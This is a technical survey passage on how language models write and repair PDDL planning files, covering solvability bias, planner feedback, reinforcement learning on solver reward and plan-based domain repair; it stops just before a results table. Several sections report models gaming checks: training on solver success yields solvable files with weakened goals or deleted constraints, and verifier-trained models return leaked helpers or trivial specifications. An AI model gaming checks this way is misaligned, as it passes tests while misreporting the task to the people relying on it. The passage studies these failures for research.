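GPT models made far fewer syntax errors but often got the meaning wrong. When GPT-4o defined the action of taking one block off another, it sometimes left out the effect that makes the lower block clear. A parser accepts a missing effect like this one or fault B. GPT-4o's most common errors were in the problem file, usually wrong facts in the initial state or goal.

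Newer models still make both kinds of error. *SokoBench* (2026) had GPT-5-mini write problem files for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze. Some files had syntax errors, and others were valid but described a different maze. Bavandpour and Bercher asked open-weight models to repair flawed domains. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss returned invalid or unparseable output in four domains (Floortile, GED, Hiking and Slitherlink) where the 20-billion-parameter version returned usable output. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) tests GPT-5.5 on problem files, and still reports separately whether a file passes its operational checks and whether it matches the benchmark in structure and meaning.

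### Repairs that remove part of the task

PDDL has several versions, and most tools accept only some of its features, so a tool can report an error in correct PDDL. One kind of syntax error that Hu and colleagues list is the use of a feature the parser does not support, such as a parameter that may have either of two types. The model can remove the error either by rewriting the feature in terms the tool accepts or by deleting it.

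Suppose the requester says that a vial spoils after ten minutes outside cold storage. A model might add a numeric function `(minutes-out ?v)`, have each action increase it by the action's duration, and make `pick` require `(< (minutes-out ?v) 10)`. If the planner does not support numeric conditions, deleting the function and everything that uses it produces a valid file but introduces fault F into the domain. A better repair would keep the rule by representing the minutes from 0 to 10 as objects, with facts that link each minute to the next, although this would make the file longer.

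Some repair prompts make deletion likely. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with 21 components, most of which prompt a language model to make one kind of repair. A small trained model chooses which component to run next. One component, `AgentFastDownwardsAdapter`, adapts files for Fast Downward. Its prompt includes instructions to convert numbers and durations into simpler constructs while "preserving as much of the original semantics as possible". The model must not relax duration requirements, but it must also "strip out :fluents, axioms, conditional effects, or durative constructs entirely". (Fluents here are numeric functions, and axioms are rules that derive facts from other facts.) To follow all these instructions, the model has to find a new encoding, like the one with minutes as objects.

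The system builds on *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), whose prompt also describes axioms and conditional effects as unsupported. Fast Downward accepts both, although some of its search methods do not. These prompts can therefore remove features that the planner could have used.

Mangannavar and colleagues do not measure how often this happens in their experiments. They count a run as successful if the validator accepts the final plan under the system's own final domain and problem, so the validator cannot enforce a time limit that a repair has deleted from those files. The reported success rate on calendar, meeting and trip planning, where durations matter, was 88.8 percent, but an unknown share of those successes may have lost a constraint. The paper does state that numeric functions and actions with durations are outside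 the system's scope. Its one published example that uses the adapter is the Tower of Hanoi, which needs neither.

The same validator also selects the training data. Runs that end in a valid plan become examples of good repair choices, including any that reached the plan by deleting a requirement. A language model then rates the runs for quality, which may remove some of those that deleted a requirement.

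Other systems limit the language from the start. The repair prompts in *PDDLCoder* (2026) require every file to follow PDDL 1.2, a version that predates actions with durations. The function signatures of Smirnov and colleagues cannot express such actions either. Huang and colleagues instead extended the checker to support numeric conditions, which existing checkers did not, and used a planner that handles numbers, because some of their drone domains track quantities such as energy.

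## What a planner's success or failure reveals

A domain can pass every static check and still describe a task that no sequence of actions completes. A repair loop can test for this by running a planner on the generated domain and a problem file. The two files are *solvable* if at least one plan exists for them. The planner may find a plan, prove that none exists, or stop at a limit on time or memory. If it stops at a limit, solvability remains unknown, and some loops set tight limits. The agent in *PDDLCoder* gets one minute and 4 gigabytes of memory per planner run, and if the planner times out, the agent receives only a notice saying so.

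Solvability is a biased test. It can expose a domain that forbids too much, but it usually misses a domain that allows too much.

### Why the test favors permissive domains

The bias follows from monotonicity, which means that relaxing a domain never invalidates a plan if preconditions and goals only require facts to be true. An edit relaxes a domain if it removes a precondition, removes a delete effect or adds an add effect. Removing a precondition keeps existing plans valid even if it required a fact to be false, because preconditions don't affect the next state. *Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result in terms of the opposite edits. If a plan works after someone adds preconditions, removes add effects or adds delete effects, it also worked before.

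Any problem that is solvable in the intended domain is therefore also solvable in every domain that differs from it only by such weakenings, so the planner reports no failure. And when a problem has no plan, an edit to the domain can create one only by weakening the domain somewhere. Weakening is sometimes the right repair, as with fault B, where `drop` lacks an add effect. But a loop that checks only solvability never gives the model a reason to add a missing precondition.

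Weakening a domain can also make almost any planning failure disappear. If a model removes every precondition and delete effect, a planner can solve any problem whose goal facts each hold at the start or appear among some action's effects. In the vial domain, removing just the two preconditions of `drop` lets a planner solve the two-vial problem in two steps, by "dropping" each vial in room B without ever picking it up.

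The rule for effects can fail when actions have negative preconditions. Suppose the fuller vial domain, in which `pick` requires the absence of `(too-warm ?v)`, mistakenly gives `cap` the extra effect `(too-warm ?v)`. The robot can pick up a vial only after it has been capped, but capping now makes `(too-warm ?v)` true and blocks `pick`, so the added effect makes the problem unsolvable. Time limits can also hide the bias, because a weaker domain allows more actions in each state and the planner may run out of time before finding a plan, even though one exists.

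### What a planner finds in the vial domain

The table gives the length of the shortest plan under each fault for the two-vial problem and a one-vial version of it.

| Domain | One vial | Two vials |
|---|---|---|
| Intended domain | 4 | 9 |
| Fault A, with `gripper-empty` declared but never true | No plan | No plan |
| Fault B: `drop` never frees the hand | 4 | No plan |
| Fault C: `pick` does not require a free hand | 4 | 7 |
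| Fault D: `pick` does not require a cap | 3 | 7 |
| Fault E: `drop` requires a cap | 4 | 9 |
| Fault F: no record of warm vials (both vials cold) | 4 | 9 |

Fault B prevents the planner from solving the two-vial problem because the robot can pick something up only once. The one-vial problem needs only one pick, so the planner returns the same four steps as in the intended domain: cap, pick, move, drop. An over-restrictive domain can therefore pass if the problem is too easy. Huang and colleagues varied the difficulty of their drone problems for each domain. Three need one or two actions, three need nearly every action, and three need all of them. A missing effect is more likely to make the planner fail on the harder problems.

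Faults C and D pass both problems. Their plans are:

```
Fault C                     Fault D
1  (cap v1 room-a)          1  (pick v1 room-a)
2  (cap v2 room-a)          2  (move room-a room-b)
3  (pick v1 room-a)         3  (drop v1 room-b)
4  (pick v2 room-a)         4  (move room-b room-a)
5  (move room-a room-b)     5  (pick v2 room-a)
6  (drop v1 room-b)         6  (move room-a room-b)
7  (drop v2 room-b)         7  (drop v2 room-b)
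```

Someone who knew that the task takes nine steps would be suspicious of a seven-step plan. This check requires outside knowledge of the right length and a planner that looks for the shortest plan. *PDDLCoder* configures Fast Downward to return the first plan it finds, which is faster but makes the plan's length less informative.

Language models make mistakes like fault C. *PDDLCoder* describes a test domain in which a robot arm moves colored rings between pegs, and reports that models' plans frequently move a ring while another is on top of it. A planner accepts such a plan if the domain has no precondition against it. The paper's system therefore treats an unsolvable domain and a solvable one whose plan conflicts with the task as separate conditions that need different tools.

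### How often a missing term blocks every plan

Mahdavi and colleagues measured how often a planner fails when terms are missing from a correct domain. In each of 15 planning environments, they deleted between zero and ten terms at random from the domain's preconditions and effects, then ran a planner on the damaged domain with the correct problem files. On average, the planner found no plan in about 14 percent of cases with one term missing and about 30 percent with three missing.

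They present this as evidence that domains are brittle, since one small omission can make planning impossible, but the planner still found a plan after about 86 percent of single omissions. Where preconditions and goals are positive, the monotonicity argument also shows that the only omission that can block a plan is a missing add effect.

The vial domain has 19 terms: ten preconditions, five add effects and four delete effects. Removing any one of the add effects makes the two-vial problem unsolvable, but removing any other single term does not, so a planner would detect 26 percent of single deletions. On the one-vial problem, it would detect four of the 19, or 21 percent. The lower average of Mahdavi and colleagues is plausible for larger domains, where a problem may not need every action or may have more than one route to its goal.

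If each deletion independently had a 14 percent chance of blocking every plan, three deletions would block every plan in 36 percent of cases, more than the measured 30 percent. One possible reason for the difference is that a later deletion can make the problem solvable again. If `cap` loses its only effect, the robot can never pick up a vial, but if `pick` then loses its requirement for a cap, the robot can. Another possible reason is that some environments are more sensitive to deletions than others, which lowers the average. Mahdavi and colleagues expect failures to be more common in practice, because a model may also write extra terms or a faulty problem file.

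### Why a failed search does not locate the fault

When a planner does fail, the model still has to work out what to change. Under fault B, the two-vial problem has just 30 reachable states, so a planner can visit them all and confirm that none has both vials in room B, though eight have one vial there. Each state follows correctly from the domain as written, so the search does not show that the fault is an effect missing from `drop`.

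Several edits would restore a plan:

- Add `(hand-free)` to the effects of `drop`. This is the correct repair and gives the nine-step plan.
- Remove `(hand-free)` from the preconditions of `pick`. This introduces fault C and leaves fault B in place, and the robot carries both vials at once in seven steps.
- Remove `(not (hand-free))` from the effects of `pick`. The robot's hand is then always free, and it can again carry both vials in seven steps.

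All three fixes are single edits, so telling the model to change as little as possible doesn't favor the right one. Rerunning the planner doesn't help either, because it will succeed with any of them. The model has to choose based on the description and general knowledge about grippers.

Mahdavi and colleagues argue that a failed search gives the model no information about which part of the files is wrong, so they use sequences of actions that the environment accepts or rejects one at a time. Their claim is slightly too strong, since some failures produce useful information before the search begins. When a problem is unsolvable, *PDDLCoder* extracts from Fast Downward's output the number of reachable facts, the number of concrete actions, the actions removed because their preconditions or effects are impossible, and whether the goal can be satisfied. This would help with the poorly repaired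 version of fault A, where `pick` is impossible from the start, but probably not with fault B, which Fast Downward's reachability calculation does not detect.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a more favorable example in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*. A model writes a problem file about deliveries but forgets to state that two locations are connected. No truck can move, and the planner's output points to the missing connection because the fault leaves an action with a precondition that nothing can satisfy. Even then, if the model could also edit the domain, it could remove the failure by deleting the requirement that locations be connected.

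### Training a model on solver success

A repair loop puts mild pressure on a model to produce solvable files, and reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, applies much stronger pressure. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with a reward that comes from a planner. The model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, reads a task in plain language and writes both the domain and the problem file. The tasks come from four domains in the PlanBench benchmark: BlocksWorld, Mystery BlocksWorld (the same domain with renamed objects and predicates), Logistics and Gripper. Fast Downward has 60 seconds to find a plan, and a timeout counts as failure.

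An output counts as *solved* if the planner finds a plan for the model's own files. It counts as *faithful* if it also passes a comparison with reference files, which the researchers used only for evaluation. The comparison has three requirements:

1. The goal is equivalent to the reference goal, after names are standardized.
2. The objects and their types are preserved.
3. The actions behave like the reference actions, judged by matching their preconditions and effects and by replaying the plan under the reference rules.

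*Drift* is the share of solved outputs that are not faithful. Because the third requirement depends partly on matching preconditions and effects, some harmless differences may count as drift.

The full method gives one model three roles. The Actor writes the files, the Judge predicts whether the planner will succeed, and the Editor repairs the files up to five times, using the planner's messages. The Actor's reward is 1 if its first draft is solvable and 0 otherwise, plus 0.3 times the Judge's score, which lies between 0 and 1. The Editor's reward is 1 for a solvable final draft, minus 0.1 for each repair.

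Zhang and colleagues also compared the method with untrained models, also limited to six planner calls per task. One of these baselines, LLM+P, prompts a model to translate the task into PDDL and passes the result to a planner.

| Method | Solved, % | Faithful, % | Drift, % | Average planner calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, up to six independent attempts (LLM+P) | 34.8 | 27.1 | 22.1 | 5.2 |
| Qwen, revising after planner messages | 49.8 | 37.5 | 24.7 | 4.7 |
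| GPT-4o, revising after planner messages | 54.3 | 43.0 | 20.8 | 4.5 |
| Training on solver success alone | 39.8 | 25.6 | 35.7 | Not reported |
| Full method without the Judge | 44.1 | 29.4 | 33.3 | Not reported |
| Full method | 70.8 | 66.3 | 6.4 | 3.2 |

The model trained on solver success alone had a solve rate five points higher than Qwen's independent attempts but produced slightly fewer faithful files, so the extra successes did not reflect more correct formalizations. This comparison is approximate because the matched-budget test did not include the trained model.

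The second row is closest to an ordinary repair loop. Planner messages raised Qwen's solved share by 15.0 points and its faithful share by 10.4, so about two thirds of the net gain was faithful. Repairing for solvability was useful here. Drift rose by 2.6 points, within the reported margins of error. But about a quarter of the solved files still described a different task, and a loop that stops at the first plan would have accepted all of them.

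The kinds of drift also changed with training. The table gives each kind as a share of all drifting outputs and, in brackets, as a percentage of all tasks. The bracketed percentages are calculated from the published figures.

| Kind of drift | Solver success alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened goals | 38.4 (5.5) | 18.6 (0.8) |
| Changed objects or types | 21.7 (3.1) | 12.4 (0.6) |
| Changed action schemas | 24.6 (3.5) | 47.2 (2.1) |
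| Omitted constraints | 15.3 (2.2) | 21.8 (1.0) |

Weakened goals were the largest category of drift after training on solver success alone. A model that writes its own problem file can set an easier goal, such as one vial in room B instead of two. Under the full method, changed actions made up nearly half of the remaining drift. The percentage of tasks with changed actions fell from 3.5 to 2.1, but their share of the drift rose because the other kinds shrank faster.

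These results cover the domain and problem files together, so they do not show how often the domain alone is wrong. A loop that repairs only the domain, with problem files from another source, cannot weaken the goals but can still delete preconditions. The study does not measure how often a model would do this if it were the only option.

Models trained against program verifiers find similar shortcuts. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model earned full reward by returning a helper function that the specification had leaked, instead of writing the intended algorithm. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write the specifications themselves and gives no reward for trivial ones such as `ensures true`, because an empty specification that verifies could otherwise score higher than a meaningful one that fails. A planning system could likewise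 reject empty plans and actions without preconditions. That filter would not catch Fault D, which leaves nine of the domain's ten preconditions in place.

### Whether a judge trained on solver outcomes can detect drift

The large fall in drift is surprising because the Judge is trained only to predict whether the planner will succeed, without any labels for faithfulness. The planner's result is fixed for a given pair of files, so a perfect Judge would score every solvable pair 1, even if the pair describes the wrong task.

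Zhang and colleagues answer with a bound. Let $s_J$ be the Judge's score, and let $C$ be 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is not. Let $\varepsilon$ bound the probability that solver success and correctness disagree, and let $\delta_J$ be the largest error the Judge makes in predicting solver success. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,|s_J - C|\,\right] \leq \varepsilon + \delta_J.$$

If the planner's result usually matches correctness and the Judge usually predicts that result, the Judge's prediction usually matches correctness too. To argue that $\varepsilon$ is small, Zhang and colleagues cite *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, in which the gap between solvability and correctness was typically well below 10 percentage points. But the models in that paper had not been trained to satisfy a planner. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiment, training on solver success alone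 produced a gap of 14.2 points.

They also tested the Judge directly on 3,110 outputs. Its average score was 0.19 for unsolved files, 0.48 for solved but unfaithful files, and 0.76 for faithful ones. When a faithful and an unfaithful output both passed the planner, the Judge scored the faithful one higher about 89 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Judge detects signs of structural quality beyond solvability.

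The experiment is better evidence than the bound, and the two are hard to reconcile. The correct prediction for a solved file is 1, so an average score of 0.48 for solved but unfaithful files means that $\delta_J$ is at least 0.52. The bound then allows a larger average error than the 0.5 of a Judge that always outputs 0.5. The Judge can detect drift only because it is bad at predicting solver success for these files. This is probably because it cannot run a planner and must base its score on how the files look, and files that distort the task tend to look like files that fail. If so, a Judge that predicted solver success more accurately would be less useful for detecting drift.

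The Judge's direct influence on the Actor's reward is also small: the difference between 0.76 and 0.48, multiplied by 0.3, is about 0.08, compared with a reward of 1 for solving the problem. A small but consistent difference can still steer training, and removing the Judge did raise drift to 33.3 percent. But the published results without the Judge appear to conflict. One table lists a success rate of zero on Mystery BlocksWorld for the Actor and Editor without the Judge, while another lists 13 percent faithful success on the same domain for the method without the Judge. Unless these are different variants, at least one of the figures must be wrong.

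A second reason, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that the three roles share about 95 percent of their parameters. A change that helps the Actor exploit the planner would usually also disturb the Judge or the Editor, so fewer such changes are available. Their proof assumes that the other two roles constrain every direction in the shared parameters. Three separate models scored zero on Mystery BlocksWorld, which is consistent with this explanation, but a failure this complete could also have other causes.

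### Repairing the problem file

Jiang and colleagues use planner feedback to repair problem files while keeping the domain fixed. Their benchmark, NL-PDDL-Bench, covers 13 domains. A program uses templates to generate each description from the reference problem file, and a model translates the description back into PDDL. If the planner fails, the model has up to five rounds to repair the file and is instructed to make small edits and preserve the meaning of the task.

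A correct, fixed domain rules out the faults in the vial table, but not the bias toward permissive files. With positive preconditions and goals, adding facts to the initial state or removing facts from the goal never invalidates a plan. Jiang and colleagues therefore also measure agreement with the reference in two ways. *Fact overlap* is the number of facts that appear in both files divided by the number that appear in either. *Consistency* requires the planner to have the same outcome on both files and, if it succeeds, to return plans with similar costs and actions. A file with a missing goal would often fail this check because its plan would be too short.

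The table compares fine-tuned models on 1,000 test problems before and after adding planner feedback. Planner success is the share of the files that parse.

| Model | Planner success, % | Fact overlap, % | Consistency, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 80.1 → 80.7 | 82.5 → 82.8 | 80.1 → 81.2 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 77.2 → 78.9 | 81.2 → 80.8 | 77.0 → 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 54.6 → 58.3 | 55.2 → 57.0 | 56.0 → 58.1 |
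| gpt-oss, 20B | 29.7 → 37.6 | 29.2 → 31.5 | 30.5 → 38.4 |

For Llama, most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, which raised planner success from 9.7 to 80.1 percent before any repair. Feedback added 0.6 points. The gains were larger for the weaker models, but fact overlap did not always rise with planner success. Qwen3's planner success rose by 1.7 points while its overlap fell by 0.4. Fine-tuning made gpt-oss worse, and feedback brought its planner success back to the original model's level, 37.5 percent. Its fact overlap stayed at 31.5 percent, compared with 39.9 percent originally, so its files had less in common with the references despite a similar rate of planner success.

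The consistency scores should be read with some caution. The planner had solved every test problem's reference file when the benchmark was built, so a generated file should be consistent only if the planner solves it too. Yet consistency is higher than planner success in 9 of the 12 published combinations of model and method. The planner may have failed on some reference files when it ran again, and failing on both the reference and the generated file counts as agreement.

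The training method can also have this bias. Jiang and colleagues fine-tune the model on correct files and also train it to prefer a reference file to an altered one, which must be unsolvable or have a substantially worse plan. If "worse" means higher cost, a file that omits part of the goal would usually not qualify, because its plan has a lower cost than the reference plan.

Sometimes the preference for solvable files is explicit. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* uses a model to review problem files. When a description has two possible readings and only one keeps the problem executable, the model is instructed to prefer that one "unless the natural language clearly rules it out". This is often sensible, since people seldom ask for the impossible on purpose, but it can favor the wrong reading. Suppose the robot has no `cap` action and the description does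 not mention whether the vials have caps. Assuming that they do makes the problem solvable. If the real vials are open, the correct answer is that the robot cannot do the job, and the prompt makes the reviewer less likely to reach it.

### Goals that should be unreachable

A planner can expose an over-permissive domain when it is given a problem that should have no solution. Pozanco and colleagues describe this use of planning, which researchers have applied to computer security and cryptographic protocols. The goal is a state that should never occur. If the planner finds a plan, the plan shows step by step how the flaw allows that state. If the planner proves that no plan exists, the system cannot reach that state in that problem. In their example, an approval process should never both approve an application and escalate it, but the planner finds a way to do both by submitting the application,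 escalating it and then approving it directly.

For the vial robot, the goal `(and (holding v1) (holding v2))` exposes fault C. The planner can reach it in four steps by capping both vials and picking up both, although it is unreachable in the intended domain. Exposing fault D needs a goal that requires a fact to be false, such as `(and (holding v1) (not (capped v1)))`, which a single `pick` reaches. No such goal can expose fault F, because the domain has no predicate for a warm vial. Writing these goals also requires knowing which states should be unreachable, whereas an ordinary solvability test needs only a task that should be possible.

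Pozanco and colleagues also automate the repair. Their algorithms search for the smallest set of edits that makes the bad state unreachable, where each edit adds a precondition, removes an add effect or adds a delete effect. These edits can only restrict the domain, so the bias is now towards domains that allow too little. For fault C, adding `(hand-free)` to the preconditions of `pick` stops the robot from holding two vials. Removing `(holding ?v)` from its effects does too, but then the robot can never hold anything. Each repair is a single edit, and Pozanco and colleagues acknowledge that the best choice depends on what the actions mean. Running the planner on the original two-vial problem would distinguish the two repairs, because only the added precondition leaves the problem solvable.

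## Known plans, forbidden plans and required steps as tests

When a planner finds a plan, some repair loops pass it to a plan validator such as VAL as a further check. What that check means depends on which domain the validator uses. If it uses the generated domain, it applies the same preconditions and effects as the planner, so the plan passes unless the planner has a bug or the two programs interpret a PDDL feature differently. With fault D, for example, `pick` does not require a cap, and the planner returns seven steps in which the robot never caps a vial. The validator accepts them under the faulty domain, although the first step is inadmissible in the intended one. Validating a plan this way tests the planner. A test of the domain needs evidence from outside it, and there are three common forms:

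- A *reference plan* is a plan that works in the reference domain, or that someone knows to work in practice.
- A *forbidden plan* is an action sequence that goes wrong at a stated step. The number of that step is the *failure index*.
- An *action landmark* is a set of actions of which at least one must occur in every plan for a problem.

### What each test exposes

For the two-vial problem, the nine-step plan can serve as the reference plan, and the seven-step plans that a planner finds under faults C and D as forbidden plans. The plan for C has failure index 4, where the robot picks up `v2` while still holding `v1`. The plan for D has failure index 1, where the robot picks up an uncapped vial. The landmarks include `(cap v1 room-a)`, `(cap v2 room-a)` and `(move room-b room-a)`, the last because a robot with one gripper has to come back for the second vial.

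| Fault | Reference plan | Forbidden plans | Landmarks, checked on the shortest plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: `drop` never frees the hand | Fails at step 7 | Both stop where they should | No plan to check |
| C: `pick` does not require a free hand | Passes | The one for C runs past step 4 | The return trip is missing |
| D: `pick` does not require a cap | Passes | The one for D runs past step 1 | Both caps are missing |

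Every plan for the intended domain still works in a domain that is only over-permissive, so no reference plan can fail there. A domain that is only over-restrictive allows only plans that also work in the intended domain, so its plans satisfy every landmark and no forbidden plan can execute past its failure index.

Landmarks are weaker evidence than forbidden plans because they ignore the order of the actions. Suppose the feedback on fault D is that plans should contain `(cap v1 room-a)`. The model could make `pick` require a cap, which is correct, or make `drop` require one, which is fault E. With both D and E in the domain, the robot can never put down a vial it picked up uncapped, so every plan for the two-vial problem caps both vials. All the landmarks hold and the reference plan works, but the domain now has two faults instead of one. The forbidden plan for D still exposes the problem,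 because it should stop at step 1 but stops at step 3.

### Feedback from reference plans and landmarks

Oswald and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback in their 2026 pipeline. They used eight domains, including Blocksworld, the elevator domain Miconic, and two domains that the models could not have seen in training. Each domain had five problems for feedback, each with at most two reference plans, and five other problems for scoring. A program computed the landmarks from the reference domain. They tested GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and deepseek-chat, and ran each combination of model, domain and feedback 20 times, ten for each of two descriptions.

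If a reference plan fails in the generated domain, the model receives the problem, the plan and VAL's output, which identifies an action whose preconditions do not hold or reports that the plan does not reach the goal. For the landmark test, the pipeline runs a planner on the feedback problems using the generated domain, then looks for landmark actions in the resulting plans.

The paper describes the rule for a landmark message in two ways. According to the method section, the pipeline sends a message if none of the plans contains an action from the landmark. The prompt, however, contains one plan and a statement that a landmark action should have occurred in it, which suggests that each plan is checked separately. With fault D, the two shortest plans omit both capping steps, but a larger sample would probably include plans in which the robot caps a vial anyway. One such plan would suppress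 the message under the first rule but not under the second. With fault B, the planner finds no plan for two vials, so the first rule, taken literally, produces a message for every landmark, while the second produces none.

The pipeline chose messages either at random or by best-first search over a tree of drafts. The search repeatedly selected the most promising draft and requested a separate revision for each of up to ten messages. It could expand 15 drafts, so it could request up to 150 revisions, ten times as many as with random choice.

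The table gives the average HDE, which measures to what extent plans from the generated domain are valid in the reference domain and vice versa. The number of perfect scores in 160 runs is in brackets.

| Feedback | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | deepseek-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% (30) | 54% (17) | 44% (13) |
| Landmarks, random choice | 61% (42) | 71% (35) | 48% (22) |
| Landmarks, search | 61% (42) | 72% (27) | 51% (20) |
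| Plans, random choice | 58% (44) | 64% (31) | 47% (15) |
| Plans, search | 65% (46) | 68% (28) | 46% (17) |
| Both, random choice | 61% (37) | 67% (32) | 45% (11) |
| Both, search | 66% (43) | 71% (34) | 48% (18) |

Feedback clearly helped the two GPT models, with GPT-5-mini gaining 10 to 18 points. For deepseek-chat, five of the six gains were 1 to 4 points. These could be chance, since the published errors imply a standard error of about 2 points for each average. The best combination produced a perfect score in only 29 percent of runs.

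Landmarks should help more than reference plans if the drafts mostly lack preconditions, because a missing precondition usually leaves reference plans valid. GPT-5-mini and deepseek-chat did score higher with landmarks alone than with plans alone, but GPT-5-nano scored higher with plans when the pipeline used search.

In some domains feedback made the results worse. GPT-5-mini's unrevised Blocksworld drafts averaged 80 percent. No form of feedback improved on that, and randomly chosen landmark messages lowered the average to 71 percent. Combining plan and landmark messages could also do worse than using one kind alone. On Hiking, GPT-5-mini averaged 90 percent with randomly chosen plan messages and 77 percent when landmark messages were added to the pool.

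Search usually helped, but there were large exceptions for GPT-5-mini:

| Domain and feedback | Random choice | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, landmarks | 87% (6 of 20 perfect) | 65% (1 of 20) |
| Hiking, plans | 90% (8 of 20) | 67% (3 of 20) |
| Miconic, both | 93% (10 of 20) | 70% (3 of 20) |

One possible cause is the score that guides the search. It combines a draft's depth in the tree with the number of reference plans that fail, and the search ends when none fails. No reference plan fails on a draft with fault C or D, so the search would accept that draft immediately, even if landmark messages remained. Random choice would continue until the landmarks held. This could explain the results for Flow and Miconic, but not for Hiking, where both variants used only reference plans.

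The hardest domain was pacman-63, which received a perfect score once in 420 runs. Oswald and colleagues emphasize that GPT-5-mini, with both kinds of feedback and search, reached a perfect score at least once in every domain, but for pacman-63 that claim depends on this single run. Pacman-63 is also the only one of the eight domains whose reference actions delete nothing. If a model has Pacman leave his old square when he moves, as in the game, that alone may make its domain disagree with the reference.

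### The domain repair problem

In this pipeline the language model decides which edit to make, but the edit can also be computed. Lin and colleagues define the *domain repair problem*, which starts from a flawed domain and one or more tasks. Each task comes with positive plans, which should work, and negative plans, each with a failure index. Each permitted edit, called an atomic repair, adds or removes one precondition or effect, and its predicate can use only the action's parameters.

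A solution is a set of atomic repairs, none of which undoes another. After the repairs, every positive plan must run and reach its goal, and every negative plan must run until the action at its failure index, which must be inapplicable. Lin and colleagues look for the smallest solution because it preserves as much of the original domain as possible.

The smallest solution may not be unique. For each fault, the next table shows how many single edits satisfy one test, and how many of those also satisfy a second test of the opposite kind.

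| Fault | Test | Edits that satisfy it | Edits left after the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Nine-step reference plan | 5 | 1 |
| C | Seven-step plan with failure index 4 | 2 | 1 |
| D | Seven-step plan with failure index 1 | 5 | 1 |

For fault B, the reference plan works again if `drop`, `move` or `pick` frees the hand, or if `pick` stops requiring a free hand or stops occupying it. Only the edit to `drop` is correct, and one forbidden plan rules out the other four. In that plan, the robot caps both vials, picks up `v1`, crosses to room B, comes back, and tries to pick up `v2`. The plan's failure index is 6, meaning that it should fail at step 6. It already does so in the domain with fault B, so it does not help detect the fault, but it prevents a repair that would make the domain too permissive.

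For fault C, the correct edit makes `pick` require a free hand. The other edit gives `pick` the effect `(not (robot-at ?r))`, so the robot is no longer in the room after picking up a vial. This stops it from picking up a second vial, but also from moving, so the reference plan fails at step 4. For fault D, the four wrong edits all stop the robot from picking up anything in this problem, for example by requiring it to be holding the vial already. The reference plan eliminates all four.

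No combination of such plans leads to a repair for fault F, because atomic repairs cannot add the missing predicate for warm vials. In *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, a survey of ways to change a planning task, Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026) note that researchers seldom consider modifying the available facts. They add that plan-based repair methods only change existing actions and never create new ones.

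### Searching for the smallest repair

Finding a smallest solution is NP-complete even if actions and predicates have no parameters, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Earlier work had shown this for positive plans, and Lin and colleagues prove that it also holds with only negative ones. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a smallest set of edits that includes at least one from every list collected so far. At the start there are no lists, so the set is empty.
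2. Apply the edits to the original domain and replay all the plans.
3. Stop if every plan behaves as required.
4. Otherwise, for each plan that does not, list the edits that could correct it. Add these lists to the collection and return to step 1.

A list can also be conditional and apply only if the chosen set contains certain edits. Suppose the domain has fault B and the tests are the reference plan and the six-step forbidden plan. In the first round the reference plan fails, which produces the list of five edits. The algorithm might choose to remove the free-hand requirement from `pick`. In the next round the forbidden plan runs past step 6, which produces a conditional list that requires at least one more edit if this one is chosen. A different single edit from the first list is now a smaller solution, so the algorithm tries one. It continues this way until it reaches the edit that adds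 the missing effect of `drop`. With the reference plan alone, it would have stopped at its first choice. If no solution exists, the algorithm does not terminate.

*Towards Automated Modeling Assistance* (Lin, Grastien and Bercher, 2023) describes an earlier version that used only positive plans. This version found a smallest repair within one second for all but one of the flawed domains in its benchmark. A method that uses only positive plans cannot repair fault C or D, which need an added precondition. *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans* (Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot, 2026) also works from a positive plan and leaves out edits that add preconditions.

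Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot express the repair as a constraint satisfaction problem. Their solver found a smallest repair within a minute for 4,648 of 4,655 benchmark instances, compared with 4,623 for the 2023 method. The benchmark was made by adding random errors to up to half of the actions in correct domains. In 1,499 instances (32 percent), the domain accepted the test plan without repair. Unless some of the small domains received no errors, about a third of the known-good plans did not reveal the errors in their domains.

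To measure how much negative plans help, Lin and colleagues added errors to 15 standard domains. In each domain, they edited a random 20 percent of the actions to relax the domain and a random 20 percent to restrict it. A planner then searched for plans that were valid in either the original or the damaged version, but not both. It found 1 to 62 positive plans and 2 to 120 negative plans per domain. *Precision* is the share of proposed edits that undo a planted error, and *recall* is the share of planted errors that the edits undo.

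| Average over 15 domains | Positive plans only | Positive and negative plans |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 70% | 67% |
| Recall | 26% | 44% |

Negative plans raised recall in 14 of the 15 domains. Lin and colleagues write that precision also rose in more than half, but the published figures show that it rose in five domains, fell in seven and did not change in three. The averages above are calculated from the same figures. Lin and colleagues attribute the decreases to chance, because the algorithm chooses arbitrarily between repairs of equal size. More than half of the planted errors remained after repair, even though a solution must by definition pass every test.

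The results were much better on three domains that Lin and colleagues damaged by hand to resemble modeling errors in robotics. One was the Gripper domain that combines faults B and C, and the other two were versions of Blocksworld. Given both kinds of plans, the algorithm found every error and proposed no wrong edits. Given only positive plans, it found nothing to repair in Gripper or in one of the Blocksworld domains, because every correct plan still worked in those two domains.

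### Repairs proposed by language models

The algorithm treats `hand-free` and `capped` as arbitrary symbols. A language model can use the names, and would probably infer that `drop` should free the hand without being given any plan. Bavandpour and Bercher tested this in August 2026 with GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They used 12 of the 15 damaged domains and omitted one because its names are deliberately misleading. The models proposed edits under two prompts, one that contained only the flawed domain and one that also included the positive and negative plans.

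The table shows the two strongest models. The F1 score again combines precision and recall.

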